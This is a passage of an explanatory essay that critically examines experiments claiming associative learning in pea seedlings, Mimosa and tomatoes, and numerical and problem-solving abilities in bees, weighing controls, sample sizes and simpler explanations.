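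In a second experiment, Gagliano and colleagues trained 83 more seedlings at different points in a daily cycle of warm and cool temperatures, which set the plants' internal clocks. Seedlings trained during their daytime again mostly followed the fan. Only 47 per cent did so when the sessions ran from day into night, and 20 per cent when the sessions fell at night. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn only at times when light is normally available. But the controls also followed the last light less reliably outside the daytime, and those in the day-into-night group grew at random. The time of day may therefore have changed how the seedlings responded to light rather than their ability to learn.

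### What the percentages can show

Eight out of 13 is not an impressive majority, and the result depends heavily on what one compares it with. The published comparison is with the controls. In the same-arm group, 8 of the 13 seedlings with a breeze grew away from the last light, while none of their 10 controls did. Suppose the breeze made no difference, and 8 of these 23 seedlings were going to grow away from the light anyway. The probability that all 8 would happen to be among the 13 with a breeze is

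C(13, 8) ÷ C(23, 8) = 1,287 ÷ 490,314 ≈ 0.0026

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the outcomes in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely gives a p-value of 0.0027. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) A difference this large would rarely arise by luck, so the breeze probably did something.

The result looks very different when compared with a coin toss. If each seedling had an even chance of entering either arm, the probability that 8 or more out of 13 would enter the arm where the fan's position predicted light is 2,380 ÷ 8,192, or about 0.29. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 0.58. The table gives both comparisons for the first experiment.

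| Group | Grew where the fan predicted light | p-value against the controls | p-value against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 8 of 13 | 0.0027 | 0.58 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 9 of 13 | 0.0017 | 0.27 |
| Both groups together | 17 of 26 | below 0.001 | 0.17 |

The difference matters because the breeze could have affected the seedlings without acting as a signal. In both groups, the correct arm was the one that had not held the light last. If moving air only disrupted the seedlings' growth toward the last light, about half of them would grow into each arm, and about half the choices would be correct. Seventeen out of 26 is too close to half to rule this out, although the daytime group in the second experiment adds some support for learning.

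The controls cannot distinguish disruption from learning, because they received no breeze on the fourth day. As with Stentor, an unpaired group would be a better comparison, since it would also receive the breeze on the test day. If half of these seedlings grew each way, disruption would be the likely explanation. If they all grew toward the side where the light last appeared, the breeze must have influenced the paired seedlings because of how it had predicted light during training.

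The claim currently depends on the control seedlings having always grown towards where the light had last been. If they had done so only slightly more than half the time, the difference between them and the trained seedlings would have been much smaller.

### Markel's replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with the same maze design and training schedule, but with several times as many seedlings and stricter scoring. In the original study, one of the two experimenters judged each plant while the other, who had set up the experiment, recorded the result. Markel removed the fans and lights and put the plants in random order, and then an observer who had taken no other part in the work scored them, working alone. A plant counted only if it had grown more than five millimetres into one arm of the maze and not at all into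 the other.

Such precautions are especially useful when a result is not obvious at first. In Discover's *Garden greenery is brainier than you think*, Gagliano recalls going into the laboratory to dismantle a seemingly failed experiment and only then realising that the peas were doing what the team had been looking for.

Markel found no significant difference between trained seedlings and controls in either the same-arm condition (61 trained, 60 controls, p = 0.335) or the opposite-arm condition (42 trained, 40 controls, p = 0.387). The controls in both conditions had a slight tendency to grow toward the last light. In another 27 seedlings, trained with a moving light and no fan, growth did not differ significantly from chance.

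Weak controls make learning harder to detect, but a sample of this size can partly make up for that. Suppose that two-thirds of 60 trained seedlings followed the fan, roughly as in the original study, and that two-thirds of 60 controls followed the last light. Then 40 trained seedlings and 20 controls would grow away from the last light, and the p-value would be about 0.0005. If the controls grew at random, the comparison would be 40 against 30, and the p-value would be about 0.1. Markel's controls were between these cases. The replication is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but does not exclude it.

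Markel also tested whether a breeze disrupts growth toward light, by training seedlings with light alone and adding a fan only on the test day. Which arm held the fan made no significant difference. But these seedlings had little tendency to follow the last light even without a breeze, so the experiment could not show whether disruption explains the original result.

Markel tested 480 seedlings across all seven conditions but could use only 283. The other seedlings, about 40 per cent, had either entered an arm before the test day began or still not entered one when it ended. Excluding them probably did not bias the main comparisons, since trained and control groups lost nearly the same share of their plants. But a laboratory has to raise far more seedlings than it can analyse, and the results describe only those that grew at the right speed.

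### The argument over the light

The original team did not accept the replication as a fair test. Pavlov could rely on food to make a dog salivate. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argued that light did not reliably attract Markel's seedlings, so training should not be expected to make them respond to the breeze. They pointed out that they too had found no learning in the groups trained outside the daytime, when light did not consistently attract their seedlings.

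They suspected that stray light had affected Markel's results. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room of 5.3 square metres. Markel's stood close together in a cabinet of 1.5 square metres, where light might have leaked from one maze to another or reflected off the walls. A seedling that received light from several directions might grow towards any of them.

In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) agreed that the closer spacing had let in more background light, but thought it too faint to matter. The lamp inside each maze still supplied most of the light that reached the seedling, and all the lamps were on at the same times. The original photographs look much darker than Markel's, but Markel adjusted the images to a common scale and attributed most of the difference to the cameras.

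Markel found the perfect controls of the original study harder to explain than the imperfect ones. Most experiments on growth toward light use a lamp on one side for 3 to 24 hours. The peas had only an hour at a time, and the light had earlier come from the other side too. In dark-grown seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study, bending has barely begun after an hour. The light in the mazes also came mostly from above, which should weaken the response. A pea shoot swings in slow circles as it grows, so a slight bend toward the lamp might no longer determine which way the tip was pointing when it reached the fork hours later.

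These are good reasons for surprise, but they do not show what happened in the original mazes. Gagliano and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for why a replication with weak controls would miss learning, but they have not shown why their own seedlings followed a brief light so consistently. A simple test with a stationary light might have helped. Markel mentioned a pilot experiment of this kind to the journal's reviewers, but technical problems had spoiled it and Markel did not repeat it. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the seedlings in the replication responded poorly to light in general or only to light that kept changing sides.

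The two studies also used different varieties of pea, because Markel could not get the original one in the United States. Markel doubted that either variety could have gained or lost a trait as complex as learning in the few decades since they separated. A difference in how strongly they bend toward light is more plausible and would be enough to disrupt the experiment. Cvrčková and Konrádová (2022), in *Associative learning in plants*, suggest another cause. Before training, the original seedlings grew under white fluorescent lamps and Markel's under a mixture of red and blue ones. The colour of light can change a young plant's shape and its later responses. But Cvrčková and Konrádová acknowledge that if peas learn only after growing under a particular kind of lamp, the ability may not matter much to peas outdoors.

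### The attempt in Murcia

Another team, the Minimal Intelligence Lab (MINT Lab) that Calvo directs at the University of Murcia, announced a replication that might have resolved much of this. They planned to use seeds and methods from Gagliano and to preregister the study, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They also planned to film the seedlings, because an opaque maze shows only where each plant ended up. In their view, experiments with opaque mazes can neither confirm nor rule out learning.

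The project ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to a paper by Aditya Ponkshe, Calvo, Abramson and a fourth colleague. MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* summarises the paper, which lists 11 problems the team met while trying to replicate the pea experiment, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus, and proposes solutions. Its abstract reports no result for or against learning. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication of *Learning by Association in Plants*, Markel's, and marks it as failed.

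Some of these difficulties come from adapting the experiment to the pace of a plant. An experimenter can ring a bell for the same dog many times and watch its response develop, but a pea seedling can be tested only once, because it grows into one arm and cannot go back. Each test takes about two weeks of work, and seedlings that grow a little too fast or too slowly give no result. The training also has to be long enough for the plant to respond but short enough to finish before the plant reaches the fork. Sessions of several hours might have produced a more reliable bend toward the light, but fewer would have fitted into three days.

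Filming would help with several of these problems because it would show when each shoot began to bend, how far it swung as it grew, and whether the breeze changed its course before it reached the fork. An experimenter could then measure a gradual response over many hours and include data from seedlings that never entered an arm. Experimenters could also choose a plant that moves repeatedly without having to grow in a new direction.

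### Whether Mimosa counts periods of light

Mimosa leaves fold at night and open in the morning, and they sway a little throughout the day. Vishton and Bartosh used these slower movements to test whether the plants count periods of light. They planted five seeds in each of 18 cups and later moved the plants into a tent with lamps on a timer. For 74 days, the lamps came on for 12 hours on two days out of every three and stayed off on the third. A camera took a picture every 20 seconds, and software measured how much each picture differed from the one before.

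Vishton and Bartosh were most interested in the six hours before the lamps were due to come on. The tent was dark during these hours on all three days, so a difference in movement could not be a direct response to the lamps. For about the first 12 days, the plants did not move less before a dark day than before a lit one. A difference then developed, and over the whole period the plants moved about 6 per cent more before lit days than before dark ones. Vishton and Bartosh suggest that the plants had learned that a long darkness follows two periods of light.

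But a plant could follow this schedule without counting, because the pattern repeated every 72 hours and an internal clock with that period would produce the same behaviour. To separate counting from timing, Vishton and Bartosh shortened each "day" to 20 hours. They report that the plants adapted immediately and continued to move less before the dark days. The averages were consistent with this, but with only six usable cycles, the difference in the hours before light was not statistically significant (p = 0.415), which is too weak a result to show that the plants had carried the pattern over to the new schedule.

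In the last phase, the length of the day changed at random, between 10 and 32 hours, after every three-day cycle. The expected difference appeared when days lasted between 12 and 24 hours, and the opposite difference appeared outside that range. Vishton and Bartosh speculate that shorter periods of light are too brief for the plants to register, and that longer cycles are too long for them to remember. They acknowledge that they chose these limits after seeing the results. Researchers would have to predict the limits before running a new experiment, because almost any irregular set of results contains some range where the expected pattern appears.

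Even a clear result in all three phases could have reflected the amount of light the plants received rather than counting. Within a cycle, two periods of light contain twice as much light as one. A plant that moved less after receiving a lot of light over the past couple of days would seem to be counting, whatever the length of the day. Vishton and Bartosh argued that accumulated light or fatigue would not explain why the pattern took about two weeks to emerge. But the plants were growing during those weeks, and larger or older plants may respond differently to the same amount of light.

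A control group of plants of the same age could have tested this by receiving the same number of lit and dark days in an unpredictable order, leaving no pattern to learn. If these plants too came to move less after two lit days, growth and accumulated light would explain the result. There was no such group, and no group stayed on the 24-hour schedule when the others changed to 20 hours. Another useful test would compare two six-hour periods of light with one of 12 hours, which differ in number but not in total light. Experimenters who study number in bees and monkeys have to separate number from quantity in a similar way.

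Another weakness is that the experiment followed only one group of plants through many cycles. The 18 cups held up to 90 plants, but these grew close together and often touched, and the software measured movement in the whole picture, so a single plant could have produced the effect. Vishton and Bartosh defend this by arguing that one talking pig would be enough to prove that pigs can talk. But a talking pig would be unmistakable, while a 6 per cent difference in the movement of a crowded tray has many possible causes, and it takes several independent groups of plants to tell them apart. Vishton and Bartosh do not claim to have settled the question, and they call for replication with more controls.

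### Strawberries and tomatoes

Other researchers have looked for associations without a maze. Latzel and Münzbergová trained wild strawberries, which spread by sending out runners, to find rich soil either in the light or in the shade. They then tested where the plants grew when neither place offered extra nutrients. Mallatt and colleagues found the results inconsistent. Plants that had found nutrients in the light later grew more by weight in lit patches, as expected if they had learned, but they did not send more offshoots there. A chemical treatment meant to erase any learning had one significant effect, which was the opposite of the one predicted. When an experiment measures several things and only some come out as expected, the expected results are weaker evidence than if they had been the only ones measured.

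Mallatt and colleagues conclude that classical conditioning in plants "remains unproven". They also argue that conditioning does not require consciousness, because it is possible in a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have cut its connection to the brain. Like the simulated gene networks, the spinal cord is a hard case for anyone who takes associative learning as sufficient for cognition.

Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, measured gene activity instead of growth. They exposed some tomato plants to five minutes of ultrasound and then immediately watered them with a solution that imitates drought. Five days later they gave these plants either ultrasound or drought alone. Two days after that, they measured the activity of four genes in the leaves, two that normally respond to drought and two that normally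 respond to ultrasound. If the plants had linked the two events, either one alone should now produce the other's usual gene response.

Three of the four genes changed roughly as predicted. Ultrasound alone raised the activity of one drought gene and lowered that of the other, as drought does, and drought alone raised the activity of one ultrasound gene. The other ultrasound gene did not change as expected. When the second treatment came ten days after the first instead of five, Farkas and colleagues found no sign of an association in any of the genes.

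Gene activity is an acceptable response to measure. Pavlov measured saliva, which is also a bodily reaction rather than a movement, and a plant's genes can respond long before its growth visibly changes. A single pairing of two short treatments is also much easier to manage than three days of training in a maze. Farkas and colleagues cite an earlier *Arabidopsis* study by Bhandawat and colleagues that took only an hour to pair sound with heat and also reported a change in gene activity when the sound was later played alone.

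Small samples are again a problem. The experiment used 168 tomato plants, but spread them over so many treatments and times that each measurement came from only three. Farkas and colleagues inferred an association partly because the responses to ultrasound and to drought did not differ significantly. With three plants in each group, the test could miss quite a large difference.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of pairing. Farkas and colleagues compared plants that received a second treatment after the combined training with plants that received only the training. This shows that the second treatment had an effect, but not that the earlier pairing was responsible. Sensitization could also explain the result, because a plant that had recently been through drought might switch on its drought genes after any disturbance. Farkas and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing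 genes that normally respond to only one of the two treatments. But they based those choices on plants with no earlier stress, and drought might change what a gene responds to even if the drought was never paired with ultrasound.

Farkas and colleagues included plants that had drought alone first and ultrasound five days later. If ultrasound affected the drought genes in those plants as much as in the plants with combined training, sensitization would be enough to explain the result. They do not report that comparison in their test of association. A closer match would be plants that received both treatments at the start, but a day or two apart. These plants would have the same history of stress, without the close timing that could make ultrasound a signal of drought.

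## Problem-solving experiments on bees

Few researchers doubt that bees learn by association, which experiments on peas and tomatoes have not established for plants. Researchers disagree about whether bees can also form concepts, count, use objects as tools or act with a goal in mind. Controls in bee experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a bee solved the problem in the intended way or found an easier one.

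### Sameness and difference

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested whether honeybees can learn an abstract relation. Kenneth Lee's *same difference* describes the set-up. A bee entered a Y-shaped maze through a hole at the base, where it met a sample stimulus. It then chose between the two arms, one of which carried the same stimulus as the sample, and got sugar solution only if it chose the match. In another version, the bee had to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample.

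The bees learned both rules and applied them to new stimuli, including ones for a different sense. A bee that had learned only "after blue, go to blue" would have no basis for choosing between two smells. Giurfa and colleagues concluded that bees can form concepts of sameness and difference.

The transfer is good evidence that the bees had learned something more general than a list of colours, but what they learned may still have been simpler than a concept. A bee that has just met the sample will find one arm more familiar than the other. It could succeed by going toward or away from whatever seems familiar, without comparing the stimuli, and this rule would work in any of its senses. A harder test would offer the bee two pairs of new stimuli, one matching and the other not. Familiarity would not help because all the stimuli would be new, so the bee would have to notice how the members of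 each pair were related.

Bees can also change strategy partway through an experiment. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, trained bumblebees to choose the larger or the smaller of two shapes. The bees seemed to have learned the rule, but during training they had switched to repeating a choice that was rewarded and changing after one that was not. This switch was evident from their sequences of choices and could not have been detected from a score well above chance alone.

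### Number and what varies with it

The longest argument over whether bees solve problems with easier strategies is about number. In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, Howard and colleagues (2018) trained honeybees with displays of one to six shapes. Some bees had to choose the display with more shapes, and others the one with fewer. A correct choice earned sweetened water and a wrong one bitter quinine, according to CNRS's *Bees and the thought of naught*. Inverse reports that after training the bees were about 75 per cent accurate for "greater than" and 68 per cent for "less than".

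The experimenters then introduced a card with no shapes. The bees trained to choose fewer shapes tended to prefer the empty card, and Howard and colleagues concluded that bees can place zero at the lower end of a scale of numbers.

In 2019 the same group reported that honeybees can add and subtract one. The colour of the shapes indicated whether to add or subtract, and the bee had to choose the display with one more or one fewer shape than the sample. *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), an interview published by Apimondia, the international beekeepers' federation, notes that the bees could apply the rules to shapes and numbers they had never seen. A follow-up, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, leaves open whether bees can add or subtract anything larger than one.

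The trouble with such displays is that more shapes usually means more of something else as well. Howard and colleagues kept the total black area the same on every card with shapes, so a bee could not simply choose the darker one. But several small shapes have more edge than one large shape of the same total area. For n equal squares with a combined area A,

total edge = 4 × √(n × A)

The table applies this to four displays that each have four square centimetres of black.

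| Display | Number of shapes | Total edge |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 2 cm wide | 1 | 8 cm |
| Four squares, each 1 cm wide | 4 | 16 cm |
| Two squares, each about 1.4 cm wide | 2 | 11.3 cm |
| Two strips, each 5 cm by 0.4 cm | 2 | 21.6 cm |

Suppose an experimenter trains a bee to choose four squares over one, and the four squares have twice the total edge length. A bee that always chooses the display with more edge will be right every time without counting.

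The experimenter can test what the bee has learned by offering it the two squares and the two strips. A bee that goes by number should choose them equally often, while one that goes by edge should prefer the strips. The experimenter can also offer the strips with the four squares. A bee that goes by number should then prefer the squares, while one that goes by edge should still prefer the strips.

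Edge length is one of these cues. Two others are the convex hull, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the shapes, and spatial frequency, which is roughly how often a pattern alternates between dark and light. The empty card measures zero on all three, so a bee that had learned to choose the card with less edge would prefer the empty one even if it had no concept of zero.

### Twenty bees and two control tests

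MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, ran tests of this kind on 20 honeybees in Finland and China. They used the displays with one to four shapes from the study of zero. In the full set, edge length and spatial frequency correlated strongly with number (0.93 and 0.92), and convex hull correlated more weakly (0.44).

Ten bees learned to choose more shapes and ten to choose fewer. Each bee trained until it got eight of ten consecutive choices right, which took about 41 choices on average. It then took three tests in which every platform held plain water. When the shapes were new but the cues still varied with number as before, 71 per cent of choices followed the rule.

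In the next test, all the displays had two shapes, but some had more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. About two-thirds of choices went to the display that the cues favoured, whereas bees that were counting should have had no preference. In the last test, the experimenters set three shapes against two that scored higher on all three cues. The bees trained on "more" tended to choose the two shapes, and those trained on "fewer" tended to choose the three. Only 37 per cent of choices were correct by number.

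The experiment was small, but three separate groups of experimenters trained the bees, and whoever analysed the test videos did not know which rule each bee had learned. MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine artificial neurons that reproduces the earlier results using spatial frequency alone. Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer had already argued in 2020 that bees in such experiments might be using cues other than number.

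These results show how 20 bees solved one task, but not that bees are unable to count. A shopper who wants the bag with more apples will probably take the bigger one, even if they could count the apples. MaBouDi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leibovich and Henik in which adult humans compared numbers of dots. Cues such as area had little or no correlation with number, yet they accounted for half of the variation in people's responses. If relying on such cues were evidence of being unable to count, this experiment would cast doubt on whether people can count.

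### The replies

Defenders of bee arithmetic answered in 2026 with a study in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. According to Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, the evidence that bees process number becomes stronger when researchers assess the displays as a bee would see them. This is sensible to check because a honeybee sees far less detail than a person, so a computer analysing a sharp image may find differences that a bee could not see.

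According to Apimondia, the research suggests that spatial frequency may not be essential to bees' sense of number. That would count against the nine-neuron model as an account of what bees do. It would not explain the behaviour of the 20 bees. They might have been following edge length or the convex hull, because the control tests changed both of these along with spatial frequency. If the bees were counting, it is still unclear why those trained on "more" preferred two shapes to three.

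The best evidence that bees use number may come from the critics. In an earlier experiment, members of MaBouDi's team trained bumblebees on number and then showed them ten displays at once, all unrewarded. Some pairs of displays had the same number of shapes but differed in a single cue. A bee that relied on edge length, for example, would have preferred one display in the pair that differed in it. The bumblebees showed no such preference in any of these pairs. The team now recommends this test as a minimum, along with varying all the cues during training. Testing the cues separately is not enough, because an animal that has learned several may use whichever is available.

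Even so, the bumblebees may not have been counting in the ordinary sense. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports that bumblebees inspect the shapes one after another. A bee could go by how long this takes, or by a running total of the changes it sees as it flies past. Lars Chittka and Vera Vasas modelled this behaviour with only four artificial neurons. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (2018), they suggest that the bee's flight path greatly reduces the processing its brain has to do.

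MaBouDi and colleagues do not regard either strategy as a true sense of number. This seems right for duration, and an experimenter could check by spacing two shapes so far apart that they take longer to inspect than three close together. The running total is a harder case, because a doorkeeper who clicks a counter for each visitor is doing much the same thing, and most people would call that counting. The doorkeeper can also use the total for something other than visitors, but the bee might not have a comparable ability.

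For this reason MaBouDi and colleagues emphasise transfer between senses. They cite monkeys that could add up a series of shapes and tones and pick a display with the same number of squares. A tone has no edge, so only number connects it to a square. Giurfa's bees transferred a rule from one sense to another, so a similar test of number may be possible with bees.

The arithmetic result also depends on which wrong answers the bees are offered. If a bee sees three shapes and has to add one, it can choose four over two just by picking the larger option, but choosing four over five requires something closer to addition. Elizabeth Brannon, who trained monkeys on similar problems, told The Christian Science Monitor that they could solve 17 minus 7 when the choices were 10 and 5, but not when they were 10 and 9. She regards this dependence on ratio as the main hallmark of number in animals. Finding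 it in bees would not settle whether they use number, because lengths and areas are also easier to tell apart when their ratio is larger.

### Strings under a table

In a number task, the experimenter sees little more than the bee's final choice. Tasks in which the bee has to move something provide more evidence, because the experimenter can film each step and interfere with it.

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) placed blue artificial flowers containing sugar solution under a low transparent table. A string ran from each flower past the table's edge. Bumblebees that had already learned that blue flowers contain sugar tried to reach them through the tabletop. None of the 291 bees tested individually solved the problem in their first five minutes. Two of the 110 given a second chance succeeded,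 after accidentally moving the string while reaching for the flower.

Most bees could learn with help. The experimenters began with flowers only half under the table and moved them further in over four steps. Of 40 bees, 23 completed the training, which took each of them about five hours. Another 25 bees watched from a transparent chamber while a trained bee pulled strings ten times, and 15 of them then got the reward on their first attempt.

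Alem and colleagues tested whether the observers understood what the string was for by leaving it coiled, so that the first few tugs did not move the flower. Some macaques and wolves have solved this version. None of 27 observer bees did, although they had watched the same demonstrations with a straight string. The observers also failed when the string stuck out from a different side of the table. They seem to have learned where to go by watching, and then learned how to pull by trial and error, encouraged by seeing the flower come closer. Some bees no longer needed that encouragement after enough practice, as three of eight that had pulled strings more than 20 times succeeded with the coiled string.

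Another group of 15 bees watched an experimenter pull the flowers out with nylon threads, and none of them solved the task. This suggests that bees learn from watching another bee and not just from seeing the flower move, though this group may not have paid attention to a flower with no bee beside it.

This limited learning was enough to spread the technique. The experimenters put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let the foragers out in pairs. After 150 outings per colony, 54 of 104 foragers had learned to pull strings. No bees learned in three colonies without a trained bee. In one colony the technique kept spreading after the trained bee died, because bees that had learned from her demonstrated it to others. Alem and colleagues point out that a technique can therefore outlast its inventor in a group whose members have no insight into how it works.

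### An improved demonstration

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, found that bumblebees could do better than the bee they watched, which they should not do if they learn mainly where to go. The bees had to move a ball to a target to get a reward. The demonstrators had trained with the nearer balls fixed in place, so they always moved the furthest one. According to Nature Today's *Bumble bee*, each observer watched this three times. When the observers were tested alone, with all the balls free to move, they usually took the closest, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen.

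Bees that watched a live or model bee move the ball learned the task more efficiently than bees that saw a magnet move it or saw no demonstration. In the string experiments, too, seeing an object move by itself helped less than seeing a bee move it.

The choice of ball rules out exact copying. The observers had learned something like "a ball at the target brings sugar", which doesn't specify which ball to use or what route to take. This is more flexible than returning to the place where another bee found food. But it does not require a bee to compare two plans and choose the shorter, because a bee on its way to the target may meet the ball nearest the target first. The experimenters could separate these explanations by placing that ball further from the bee's entrance than the others. A bee that worked out the shortest push would go past the other balls to reach it.

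### A box that needs two pushes

Some bees learned to pull strings or roll balls without a demonstrator, so watching another bee may only have helped others learn faster what they could have discovered alone. Bridges and her team designed a task to test whether bees can also learn from others what they could not discover alone.

Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues started with a box that opened with one push, which they described in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023). A bee could push either of two tabs to turn the lid and reach sugar solution. Bees that observed a demonstrator adopted its method, but 13 bees in two colonies without a demonstrator also learned to open the box.

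In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), the team added a second step. The bee now had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push the red one, and it got no reward for moving the blue tab. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third had the same daily access for 24 days. No bee opened a box, and only one pushed the blue tab all the way.

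Training demonstrators was difficult too. The bees readily learned to push the red tab but would not touch the blue one until the experimenters put sugar under it, which they later gradually removed. Training each bee took about two days. Nine trained bees then demonstrated for 15 observers. The observers never got a reward for moving the blue tab, but five learned to open the box by themselves within 40 shared sessions, and two of those became proficient.

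The way the demonstrators moved may explain this. Some pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red tab. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement that shifted both. All five successful observers had watched squeezers, as had five of the ten that failed. Observers often walked close behind the demonstrator, and one that followed a squeezer would squeeze through too and find sugar. For that bee the task was in effect a single step, which its own reward could reinforce.

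This is a good explanation, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. If the demonstrator's technique made no difference, the probability that all five successes would fall among the ten observers with squeezers is

C(10, 5) ÷ C(15, 5) = 252 ÷ 3,003 ≈ 0.08

which is not low enough to rule out luck.

The title's claim that the behaviour is too complex for a bee to invent alone is also hard to prove. The colonies without demonstrators had much longer with the boxes than the observers did, and in an earlier study bumblebees foraged for only about eight days on average. Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might still manage it. The groups also differed in motivation. Bees without a demonstrator soon lost interest in boxes that never opened, while the observers kept seeing boxes open and sharing the food. A group that saw boxes open by remote control would have had the same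 encouragement without a bee to follow.

### A ball to stand on

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and left boxes nearby. The chimpanzees stacked the boxes and climbed up. Köhler took this as a sign of insight, meaning they had grasped the solution without learning it by trial and error. In June 2026, a group in Finland reported something similar in bumblebees.

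*Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. The bees first learned that a blue ring on the floor, which served as a flower, meant sugar. In the test, the flower was on a ceiling too low for the bees to fly under and slightly too high for them to reach from the floor. A bee could reach it by moving a foam ball underneath and climbing on top. Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes.

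About three-quarters of the fully prepared bees succeeded. Prisco reports in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* that bees familiar with the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees familiar with neither. Bhambore told Scientific American that a few bees found another way and drank while hanging from the ceiling. William James considered reaching the same end by different means a sign of intelligence, although here different bees used the different means.

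Chance could account for much of the success in the first experiment. Bumblebees roll balls without any reward, and Olli Loukola, the senior author, raised the possibility himself in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026). The arena had four pits that could hold the ball, one of them under the flower. If a bee kept rolling the ball into pits at random, its chance of having found the right one within five tries would be

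1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

which is about the success rate the researchers observed.

The later experiments are more convincing because the researchers put up barriers that kept the bee from seeing the flower from where the ball started. In one version, the bee had to get the ball past several barriers, and the researchers compared its behaviour with that of bees in an arena with no flower. In another, the bee first saw which of two compartments held the flower, then had to move the ball into one of them. Choosing the wrong compartment counted as a failure, so a bee rolling the ball at random would succeed half the time. Michigan Public reports that a new group of bees succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with the flower hidden.

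So the bees seem to have remembered where the flower was and moved the ball there. They were probably not wandering, and they were not steering by sight of the flower. It is less clear that they knew what the ball was for. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees had never been trained to roll the ball. But at one stage of the preparation, the ball had covered the flower and the bees had pushed it away to get sugar, so they had already been rewarded for moving a ball at a blue flower.

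In preparation, the bees were rewarded for pushing a ball off a flower, but not for bringing a ball to one or for climbing. Still, a bee that had only learned to associate balls, blue flowers and sugar might push a ball toward where it remembered seeing blue, and climb onto it while trying to get closer. The comparison groups cannot rule this out, because their bees had no experience of the ball and may have been wary of it. A more useful group would have got used to the flower and the ball separately, without ever moving the ball to reach sugar. If those bees also succeeded, earlier rewards for moving the ball could not be the reason.

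### Chittka's case and the sceptics'

Chittka, whose 2022 book *The Mind of a Bee* argues that insects have rich minds, thinks the bees needed some understanding to produce the new result. He told Prisco that their task was like seeing a lamp that needs a new bulb, fetching a ladder from another room and putting it in the right place. The person has to keep the lamp in mind while it is out of sight. Chittka finds the bees more impressive in this respect than Köhler's chimpanzees, which could see the banana.

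Chittka's broader case relies on the variety of tasks bees can learn that they would never meet in nature. Evolution may have given bees a routine for handling a particular flower, but it can hardly have prepared them for strings, puzzle boxes and foam balls. James Nieh, who studies bee behaviour and took no part in the ball experiment, similarly notes that bees do not normally move objects to make platforms. Chittka also rejects the assumption that a small brain can support only rigid behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with string-pulling spreading through whole colonies.

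A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that innate routines plus trial and error are enough to explain the bees' success. Bumblebees drag debris and corpses out of their nests, so they can already pull, and they can also roll balls. They have to learn which of these movements brings sugar in a new setting, and ordinary conditioning can teach them that. On this view, success at an unnatural task shows that bees can combine old movements with new cues, which they can do without understanding why the combination works.

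The string experiment supports the sceptics, since none of the observer bees succeeded when their first tugs did not bring the flower closer, and the few bees that managed without this feedback had already practised for a long time. Squeezing would explain the puzzle-box results in a similar way. Giurfa's results fit the sceptics' account less easily, because a bee cannot learn through trial and error with one set of stimuli alone how to respond to a new set perceived through a different sense. Sceptics have to add a general response to familiarity, which is still simple but is more than a routine plus a reward. To explain the hidden-flower experiment, they also have to add a memory of a place that can guide what the bee does with an object somewhere else.

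Much of the evidence for simple strategies comes from researchers who think highly of bees' abilities. Chittka co-wrote the string study, which found no insight, and the study in which bumblebees abandoned a rule for an easier habit. Loukola worked on both the 2021 critique of counting and the ball experiment. Chittka can accept these findings because he sees no clear line between conditioning and cognition. A bee that relies on several simple mechanisms may still have a mind if it can combine them flexibly. A sceptic would answer that this makes "mind" a name for flexible behaviour, and that Chittka's comparison with the ladder claims more, because someone who fetches a ladder knows that it has to be tall enough.

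Experimenters could test whether bees know this too by letting them get used to two kinds of ball, one tall enough for them to reach the ceiling flower and one too short, without letting them climb on either near a flower. A bee that understood why it needed the ball would choose the taller one on its first attempt, even if it was heavier or further away, whereas a bee that had only learned to bring a ball to a blue flower would take whichever was easier to roll.

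## Simple models that reproduce the behaviour

A sceptic who thinks simple routines explain the bees' success has to show that those routines could produce it. One way is to model a routine with a few equations or simulated neurons, run the model, and see whether it produces the behaviour. If it does, it is a sufficient simple model, meaning that the behaviour requires nothing more complex. Researchers have built such models for some of the best-known feats of slime moulds and bees, but they disagree about what the models show.

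### The maze and the railway map

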